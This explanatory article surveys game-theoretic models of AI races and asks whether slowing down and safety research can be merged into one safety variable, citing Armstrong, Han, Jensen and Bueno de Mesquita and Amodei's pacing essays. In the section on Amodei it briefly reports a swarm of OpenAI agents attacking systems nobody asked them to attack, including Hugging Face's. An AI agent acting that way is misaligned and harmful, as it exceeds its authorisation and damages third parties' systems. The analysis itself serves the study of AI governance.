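# Slowing down and safety research as separate choices in models of AI races

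## What are the different ways to make an AI race safer?

In an AI race, several developers, which may be companies or states, each try to build more capable AI before the others do. Being first may bring profit, market share or military power, but hurrying may raise the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone, including the winner. In most of this literature, that disaster is an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Economists and philosophers have studied such races with small mathematical models for about a decade, and in 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies took up the question too.

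People who want a safer AI race mean two different things by "safety". One is slowing down, which means training or releasing the next model later than one could. The other is finding methods that make a model of a given power less dangerous. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, treat the two as competing uses for the same money and effort, and do not find the choice obvious. A company can do either without the other. It can delay a model for six months and learn nothing, or run a large safety research programme while training at full speed. Formal models of AI races nevertheless tend to combine the two into a single number, a level of safety that each developer chooses, where a higher level means slower development.

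### The parts of a race model

A race model is a formal model in which rivals choose how to develop AI, each gains from being ahead, and a catastrophe harms them all. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies, each of which decides what share of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) it devotes to research on stronger AI models. A company that arrives earlier than its rivals has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe that starts at any one company destroys what all of them have at stake. Each company is under pressure to hurry because it keeps the whole improvement in its own odds, while part of the danger it adds falls on the others.

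In a model of an AI race, firms can profit during the race instead of only at the end. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so being ahead is profitable for as long as it lasts. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

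Theorists predict what the players in such a model will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices by all the players from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a small example, which it presents as the view of people who favour racing and then argues against. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other country does, each does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

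Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, doubts that AI races must look like that. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supposes that the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country alone builds superintelligence, 60 percent if your competitor gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. There is a strong case for rushing if your competitor does. But if your competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which can easily outweigh whatever the winner gains. There are then two equilibria, one in which both rush and one in which both hold back, and the players' expectations of each other help determine which one they reach.

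Much depends on the 10 percent figure. Carlsmith assumes that going slowly removes most of the danger, but whether it does depends partly on how the developers use the time.

### Hazard

Race models that run over time add up danger month by month using a hazard, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophe arrives, given that it has not yet happened. Hazards add across months, so at 1 percent a month the cumulative hazard over a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. A cumulative hazard *H* corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), which here is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because catastrophe can arrive in a later month only if it has not arrived earlier. The gap becomes large over longer periods, and ten years at the same rate give a cumulative hazard of 1.2 but a probability of about 70 percent.

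A total probability of catastrophe can also be converted into a monthly hazard. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That figure covers an 18-month takeoff at full speed, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. It implies a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or an average of 7.7 percent a month. Gan assumes that three quarters of this hazard falls in roughly the last three months, when capability climbs fastest, which gives about 35 percent a month for that period. These numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has estimated them from data. In his paper on the three companies, Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also runs a 25 percent case.

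### Four levers

A developer can lower the hazard in four ways. One is restraint, which means developing or deploying more slowly than it could, or pausing entirely. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, so delaying it tends to delay everything after it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

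Safety research produces methods for making models behave as intended. Its main branches are alignment, which tries to give models the goals their developers intend, and interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside them. For example, OpenAI's former "superalignment" team wanted to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of compute to have such systems align stronger ones. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the company had broken its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to the work. Such a promise is expensive to keep because, as Gan stresses in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), chips used for safety research neither serve customers nor advance the frontier.

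Evaluation means testing a particular model to learn how dangerous it is. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. A test slows development or makes a model safer only if developers act on the result. Gan counts testing as part of safety research, which is reasonable when the question is how compute is allocated. But a test result applies mostly to one model and becomes less useful when the next one arrives, whereas a good alignment method may also protect later models.

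Security, the fourth lever, protects model weights, methods and systems from theft and copying. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's six-week delay was an act of restraint that made room for two other levers, because the company wanted the time mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. A strategy paper from Google DeepMind, by Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), similarly distinguishes some of these measures. It combines the search for dangerous capabilities with security, access restrictions and monitoring to counter misuse.

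| Lever | What it costs | What it returns | Do rivals share the benefit? | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Revenue and position in the race | Time before the next capability level | Yes, through lower common danger | Late releases; little of the internal pace |
| Safety research | Compute and skilled people | Methods that protect later models | Yes, if published | Publications; little of the effort |
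| Evaluation | Testing time; access for outsiders | Knowledge of one model's dangers | Only if the results come out | Whatever the tester discloses |
| Security | Money and some convenience | Fewer thefts and copies | Partly: fewer dangerous copies, but less to learn from | Very little |

### Carlsmith's toy model

A year before the essay on restraint, Carlsmith had drawn a simple picture of how most of these levers fit together. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), puts AI capability on a single axis and marks two things on it for each developer. The "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far. The "safety range" reaches up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. (In race models "capability frontier" usually means something slightly different, the capability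 of the most advanced model in existence, whoever owns it.)

Three "security factors" affect whether a developer can keep the frontier within the range. Safety progress extends the range and makes it easier to be safe at a given capability. Risk evaluation means tracking the frontier and the range, and forecasting how the next step in development will change them. Capability restraint means slowing, steering or stopping development so that the frontier stays within the range. Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a heat-lamp to melt the slime and a flashlight to find it, but they also need to be able to stand still until the lamp has worked, or they will walk into slime they have already seen.

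His categories do not match the four levers exactly. Safety progress is broader than safety research because it includes limits on what an AI can reach in its surroundings and efforts to harden the rest of the world against a rogue system. Capability restraint includes limits that come from outside, such as government enforcement or a chip shortage. Protection against theft is not one of the three "security factors", despite the name, but it still matters in his picture. Each developer has its own frontier and its own range, so a thief who copies a model's weights gets the frontier at once, but gets the range only to the extent that the original developer's safety methods and habits come with the file.

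In his notes to the essay, Carlsmith acknowledges that his picture is simplified. Safety is a matter of degree, so the edge of the range depends on what probability of failure one chooses to tolerate. Risk evaluation overlaps with safety progress, because learning to make systems safe is closely tied to learning to tell when they are safe. The picture also omits how one developer's risks interact with another's.

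A larger gap here is that the toy model has no prize or payoffs, so it identifies the jobs that need doing but cannot predict whether a developer in a race would do them. Fudenberg and Koh's model has nearly the same geometry and includes the incentives. It has a safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, that rises at a constant speed whatever the firms do. The hazard is positive when the frontier is above the threshold and zero otherwise. The firms choose only how fast to go, so restraint is the only way they can make the race safer, and the model cannot show whether a firm would spend resources to raise the threshold.

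Suppose the frontier advances at speed *a* and the threshold at speed *g*, so the distance between them grows at *a* − *g*. Lowering *a* by 0.1 slows that growth exactly as much as raising *g* by 0.1, which is much of the appeal of a single safety variable. But a firm that lowers *a* gives up profit and perhaps its place in the race, while raising *g* takes researchers and compute. If both firms share the same threshold, raising it also protects the rival, even if the rival contributes nothing.

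### Amodei's case for slowing down

The difference between slowing down and investing in safety research became a practical matter in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) argues that investment in preventing risks is no longer enough and asks the industry to advance capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fudenberg and Koh record that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

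Amodei had thought little of the idea in 2023, and his reason is instructive. The question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so there was not much for alignment researchers to study. He now thinks that current models offer almost endless material, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use it to advance alignment. The argument relies on two levers at once. Restraint supplies the months, and safety research has to turn the months into protection. (Evaluation comes in as well: the first step of his plan gives outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.)

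The argument fails if either half fails. How much a year of research reduces the danger depends on how much protection a month of research at the usual effort produces, which might be called the safety yield. In Gan's scenario, a year of such research cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36 percent of what it would have been. With a tenth of that yield, the figure would be about 90 percent, and the year would hardly have been worthwhile. Nobody has measured the yield, and Gan chose it to match the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a strict safety regime could achieve. He regards Amodei's remarks about today's models as a reason for optimism, but not one a regulator could rely on.

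The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic than Amodei about how much a slowdown of a year or two would help. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that achieving very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. The disagreement is partly about China, but much of it is about how much alignment progress researchers would make in that year or two. Lifland does not believe they are that close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include a different worry among the arguments for racing, which is that alignment research advances mainly when researchers have more capable models to study and work with, so slowing AI development would slow alignment research too. Amodei held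 a similar view in 2023. He has largely kept that premise but now thinks models are capable enough.

Others would make the length of a slowdown depend on progress in other safety work, rather than setting it in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wants to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready for more.

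Anthropic's own commitments have so far been modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and describes voluntary steps by the company. In one of these, an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. Even if six more generations of models lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the dangerous level, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to twelve weeks.

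*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Both remarks fit the logic of a race model. A company that slows down alone loses ground, and the leader has the most to lose. A rule that binds every developer would prevent much of that loss.

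## What do race models predict when safety is a single choice?

The predictions of a race model with a single safety variable depend heavily on what that variable stands for and what a developer gives up to raise it. In two of the best-known models, safer developers are slower by definition. In two others, safety uses up compute or other resources that the developer could have put toward winning.

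### Precautions that cost a place in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level, which covers precautions of any kind, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and no other team finishes. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.

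A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. Its worth to the other teams depends on their enmity, *e*, which is how much a team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. If the winner's safety level is *x*, the winner's expected payoff is *x* and each loser's is (1 − *e*)*x* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

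Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *x*, the second team has to make up its whole deficit by dropping precautions, so its own safety level must be just below *x* − *D*. It would then win and expect about *x* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*x*. Overtaking pays only if

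*x* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*x*, which simplifies to *x* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to *D*/*e* without tempting the second team to cut corners and pass it. Since the leader wants its own AI to work, it sets its safety level at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If the technology and the lead stay the same but the teams mind losing more, raising enmity to 1, the safety level drops to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent.

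This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give, but they do not mention that it describes only the safest equilibrium. The leader needs to beat the second team's actual score. If the second team takes precautions of 0.3, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can take precautions of 0.6 and still win (assuming that ties go to the leader). If the second team drops all its precautions, the leader can take only 0.3. The second team then has no reason to change its choice, because it loses either way. At *e* = 0.5, every safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 is an equilibrium, and the risk of disaster ranges from 40 to 70 percent. Both teams prefer the safe end of that range, so part of the danger is a failure to coordinate, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries that each rush because they expect the other to. At *e* = 1, only the 70 percent outcome remains.

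Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when chance decides the teams' capabilities. They let each capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with equal likelihood. A large µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 1 and full enmity, their formula gives a 67 percent risk for two teams and 83 percent for five. Halving the enmity brings those figures down to about 42 and 67 percent. More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together: the average lead is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. Doubling µ also helps, and cuts the risk with two fully hostile teams from 67 to 42 percent. Their policy suggestions follow from these results. They favour mergers between teams, trust-building to reduce enmity, and research directions in which skipping precautions gains little. (They also find, more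 surprisingly, that teams who know less about capabilities can be safer.)

Neither these suggestions nor the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study reduces what a team gives up by taking precautions. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give good causes a share of any extremely large profits from AI. That narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If both teams in the dangerous case above, with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, pledge half the prize to causes that they value 60 percent as much as keeping the money, the formulas in the paper imply that effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.48. The leader gives away half of what it wins, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.30 to 0.38 because the prize is more likely to exist. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.14.

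So both sides can want the same bargain, provided that everyone signs and the winner pays. Bova and colleagues address the first condition by making the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined. Payment is harder to secure, and they acknowledge that a developer with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

This model does not represent time, and scores only rank the teams. If every team lost the same amount of capability, their leads and the risk would stay the same. A delay that all teams share therefore reduces risk in this model only if it consists of precautions. Precautions always lower a team's score, so no team can discover a safety method that does not slow it down.

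### Skipping safety steps over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race as a series of rounds. To reach supremacy in some field of AI, a developer has to complete *W* development steps. In each round it plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays a cost *c* for following precautions and obtaining ethical approvals, and it moves one step. An UNSAFE developer avoids this cost and moves *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. Being ahead earns a modest benefit in each round, and finishing first earns a large prize. Developers who tie share the winnings.

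A developer that plays UNSAFE in every round, taking no precautions, suffers a setback with probability *p* and loses everything it has earned. If it plays UNSAFE in half the rounds, the probability is *p*/2. A regulator may also catch a developer playing UNSAFE in any round, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.

Han and his co-authors use evolutionary game theory, which does not assume that developers calculate their best strategy. Instead, the members of a simulated population (100 in the main runs) play against each other, tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try something else. Each player follows one of three strategies: always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or start SAFE and then repeat whatever the opponent did in the previous round.

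In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two SAFE players share the prize after *W* rounds. Two UNSAFE players share it *s* times sooner, so they earn *s* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Players as a group therefore do better with safety when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which is the same as

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk before it spreads, because an UNSAFE player who meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be either, a SAFE player gets a quarter of the prize on average. An UNSAFE player gets three quarters, and gets it *s* times faster. The condition for safety to spread is then

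*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers take precautions out of self-interest. Between 33 and 78 percent, they skip them, although they would all be better off if nobody did, and this is where Han and colleagues want regulation. Below 33 percent, UNSAFE play spreads and also gives the group a higher payoff, so a rule against it would reduce welfare. The cost *c* appears in neither threshold because, in a short race, it is trivial next to the prize, and a careful developer mainly gives up speed.

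The conclusion that a regulator should leave a risk of, say, 30 percent alone depends on whose losses are counted. Welfare in this model is the average payoff of the players, and in the basic version a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Han and colleagues show that the thresholds stay the same if the racers share the harm, but welfare still excludes people outside the race and any loss beyond the players' winnings. The lower threshold is therefore a poor guide to when unsafe development is acceptable if it risks the kind of catastrophe that most race models are about.

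In long races, the steady benefits in each round matter more than the distant prize. At a 60 percent risk and the same speed advantage, UNSAFE players dominate short races, while SAFE and conditional players take over long ones. Precautions can even spread when the risk is so low that the players would earn more without them. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to know how long the race is before choosing a rule, and that in some long races it should encourage risk-taking. As before, this conclusion depends on whose welfare is counted.

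### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a race of this kind. Their main analysis covers 338 of them. They played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points but risked losing everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe.

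The groups differed only in the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. For a speed advantage of 1.5, Han and colleagues had derived thresholds of 33 and 78 percent, so the three risks fall below, between and above them, although the experiment's rules differed slightly from those of the model. If people behaved like the simulated players, they should choose Unsafe much less often at 90 percent than at 60.

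The difference between those two groups was negligible, about 0.03 standard deviations. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. The data therefore supported neither of the two hypotheses that the researchers had registered before collecting it.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. That group played Unsafe more often than the 60 percent group, by 0.34 standard deviations, and more often than the 90 percent group, by 0.32. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the statistical tables match the direction given here.) The effect is small to moderate, and some of it could reflect who signed up, because the group took part in a separate wave.

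The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. After a rival played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis took into account. The analysis was exploratory, but the pattern was strong and held across specifications.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of Unsafe play. This result was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (*p* = 0.11) when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate instead linked a lead to slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as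 causal, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the game so far.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about AI races. Every player had a rival, so there is no comparison with people developing the same technology alone. Reckless players could also ruin only their own winnings, which leaves out the shared catastrophe that gives companies or states a reason to care about each other's precautions. The experiment does support the claim that people respond more to a rival's last move than to the size of the risk they run. Players had only one choice to make, so matching a rival's speed also meant dropping precautions.

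### Buying safety with compute

Safety can also cost a developer money. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. The odds of winning depend on performance, so a developer with twice its rival's performance wins two times out of three. Safety determines the odds of avoiding a disaster, which would harm every developer. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, and in a variant only the winner can.

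The two outputs follow these formulas, where *X* is the amount of compute that goes to each use:

performance = *B* × *X*<sub>performance</sub><sup>β</sup>

safety = *A* × *X*<sub>safety</sub><sup>α</sup> ÷ performance<sup>θ</sup>

*A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is at safety work and performance work. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is positive, a developer that improves performance without changing its safety spending ends up less safe. If θ is negative, better systems are also safer, which might be true of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that drives badly.

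Suppose a developer increases both uses of compute by the same factor, *k*. This multiplies performance by *k*<sup>β</sup> and safety by *k*<sup>α − θβ</sup>. If α and β are both 0.5, safety rises when θ is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. For example, if safety starts at 4, the odds are 4 to 1 that this developer causes no disaster, which is an 80 percent chance. Doubling both uses of compute lowers that chance to about 74 percent if θ = 2 and raises it to about 83 percent if θ = 0.5.

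In equilibrium, too, cheaper compute makes a race between identical developers more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. The case for taxing or restricting compute therefore depends on a number that nobody knows well. Jensen and colleagues say that the evidence on safety is much thinner. They cite many studies of how performance grows with compute, but for safety they cite only a couple of early ones, on language models.

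They then ask what happens if a government or cloud provider gives one developer a discount. Gan describes the paper as a study of safety subsidies, which is slightly misleading because the subsidies lower the price of all the compute a developer buys, and the developer decides how much of it goes to safety. A very large subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily low, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use the cheap compute for safety instead of performance. A modest subsidy can raise the risk, because the developers are still racing and all have more resources to race with. Even the result for very large subsidies assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that wants better AI for its own sake may keep pursuing performance after its rivals can no longer compete.

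If only the winner can cause a disaster, a modest subsidy should usually go to the more productive developer. A bigger lead takes some of the competitive pressure off that developer, as it does in the Armstrong model. If any developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is better to subsidize the weaker developer, because a growing gap would push it to cut corners on safety. In one case with a high θ, it is best to subsidize neither.

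The model only partly supports subsidising the developer that cares more about safety. If caring means believing that safety is expensive, subsidising that developer is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is almost free and the winner alone can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ less, the subsidy can do harm. If caring means expecting to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less worried developer. Subsidising the more worried one would lead its rival to cut corners, whereas the more worried developer gives up less safety when it falls behind.

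Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters, not by proof, so a result that held for every combination they tried could still fail for others. The more serious uncertainty is which combination resembles the real industry, because the advice on whom to help reverses between combinations that all look reasonable.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

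*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from the structure of the market. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings doom. A firm that puts more into safety has less for speed, so it reaches AGI later.

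When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, with a higher risk of doom when it does. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same conclusion for teams that know each other's capabilities, but for a different reason. In their model, teams cut corners because the lead is narrower when more teams compete. The agreement makes the finding more credible, though both models assume that firms must trade safety against speed.

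The model also has a critical market size, above which a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms still race. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10, doom is worth −20 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that loses or stays out expects −8. No firm would choose to start this race, but once it has started, each firm prefers −2 to −8 and so has a reason to speed up. This could explain why the leaders of AI companies warn about AI while they build it, although they might do the same if they simply thought their own company was the safest.

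The effect of resources on safety depends on the same cutoff. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms put part of the extra resources into safety. Above the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

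This differs from the answer Jensen and colleagues give. In their model, whether cheaper compute helps depends on how much harder better systems are to make safe, while for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it depends on how many firms there are. Both could be right, but a government considering a compute tax would then need to know both things, and it could overlook one of them if it relied on either model alone.

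If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should respond by slowing down too, and according to UChicago Harris everyone can end up better off. In the Armstrong model, however, committing to safety can hurt a firm that is already ahead. If there are two teams with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, and the leader commits to total safety, the second team can overtake it while keeping its own safety level just under 0.7. The risk of disaster falls from 40 to about 30 percent, but the leader loses the race and its expected payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.35.

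Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support a common rule for selfish reasons, because a limit on everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. The economists also see some promise in a publicly supported AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed, partly because it could make private firms more careful.

### One delay in four models

| Model | What the safety variable stands for | What more safety costs | What makes the race more dangerous |
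|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions, as a level from 0 to 1 | An equal amount of score | A small lead, high enmity, more teams |
| Han and colleagues | Following safety procedures in a round, or not | Speed, plus a small fee | A short race in which the risk is too low to deter anyone |
| Jensen and colleagues | Compute spent on making systems safe | Money, or compute for performance | Cheap compute, if better systems are much harder to make safe |
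| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources not spent on speed | A later arrival | More firms sharing the same pool |

Anthropic's six-week delay, which the company wanted mainly for security and alignment work, would look different in each of these models. In the Armstrong model, the company's safety level would rise and its score would fall by the same amount. In the model by Han and colleagues, the company would play SAFE for a few rounds. It would move compute from performance to safety in the model by Jensen and colleagues, and move resources away from speed in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

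Suppose instead that the company had waited six weeks and done no safety work. In the Armstrong model, the delay would have to count either as six weeks of precautions or as a loss of capability, which makes no one safer unless it changes who wins. In the model by Han and his co-authors, a slow round is a SAFE round, so the idle delay would count as safe. Now suppose the company hired a hundred alignment researchers with money it had no other use for, and kept training at full speed. Neither model can represent this, because developers in both can become safer only by slowing down.

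The models in which safety uses up resources can describe the hiring a little better. The model by Jensen and colleagues comes closest to separating the two choices, since developers decide how much compute to put into safety and how much into performance, and can increase the first without reducing the second. They can also put less compute into performance, which makes a system safer if θ is positive. But this means building a weaker system, and the model has no way to represent building the same system six months later. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can arrive earlier or later, but each firm's resources are fixed, so putting more into safety slows it down. None of the four models lets a developer choose how long to wait and, separately, how much safety research to do while it waits.

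## When can the levers be merged into one safety variable?

A model does not always need a separate variable for every choice a developer makes. Economists often describe a factory by the lowest cost of producing each quantity of output, without tracking how the work is divided between machines and people. A race model can treat safety the same way, and may then lose nothing by ignoring the difference between slowing down and doing safety research. The following defence of the simple models, its worked example and the five conditions under which it fails are original reasoning, not results from the literature.

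### The cheapest mix

Suppose a developer needs 0.5 units of protection, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can get them from two levers, safety research and restraint, and using either one shortens its lead over its rivals. Safety research shortens the lead by half a month for every 0.1 of protection, because it takes chips and people away from capability work. Research can supply at most 0.3, because researchers know how to solve only so many problems. Restraint shortens the lead by a full month for every 0.1 and has no such limit.

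| Protection from research | Protection from restraint | Cost in months of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The developer does best to use all the research it can and make up the rest with restraint, for 3.5 months. Now hide the two levers, and give the modeller only the lowest cost, *C*, of each total level of protection, *s*:

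*C*(*s*) = 5*s*, if *s* is at most 0.3

*C*(*s*) = 1.5 + 10(*s* − 0.3), if *s* is above 0.3

At *s* = 0.5 this again gives 3.5 months. A one-variable model with this schedule predicts the same behaviour as a model with both levers, even for a developer that has no fixed target. If the developer would give up at most 0.8 months for each further 0.1 of protection, it stops at 0.3, because beyond that point each further 0.1 takes a month instead of half a month. If it would give up 1.2 months, it goes past 0.3 and starts to slow down.

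Rivals do not upset this result if each lever makes only its owner's systems safer, acts at once and only while the owner pays for it, and is as hidden from rivals as the other. Nothing that a rival cares about or can react to then depends on the mix. (These assumptions are a little stronger than necessary. Both levers could be visible, for example, as long as they were equally visible.)

So using a single safety variable is not in itself a mistake. The trouble with the Armstrong model is partly that it fixes how much speed a company loses for each unit of safety. One variable can still describe a company that hires alignment researchers with spare money, as long as the first units of safety don't slow the company down.

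The model by Jensen and colleagues already comes close to having such a schedule. Rearranging its formula for safety gives the compute that a developer must spend on safety at a given level of performance:

*X*<sub>safety</sub> = (safety × performance<sup>θ</sup> ÷ *A*)<sup>1/α</sup>

If α is 0.5, doubling safety takes four times the compute. If θ is also 1, doubling performance without changing safety takes four times the compute too. Jensen and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for the extra resources needed to make a system safe, compared with an equally capable unsafe one. They count only compute. They mention, but leave out, choices about how people use a finished system, such as letting a car drive itself on highways but not on city streets, which would be a form of restraint.

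A good cost schedule may be enough for some questions, such as whether an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous. It fails when two levers protect the developer equally at the same cost but affect rivals, later years or the technology differently.

### Methods that spread to rivals

Suppose the developer has a rival that faces the same delays from research and restraint and also needs 0.5 units of protection. If both do their own research and keep it secret, each loses 3.5 months and neither gains on the other. If the developer publishes its methods before the rival has started its research, the rival gets 0.3 units from those methods and loses only the two months for restraint, so it gains 1.5 months on the developer. A merged model gives both companies 0.5 units in either case, and leaves out the reason each might wait for the other to do the research.

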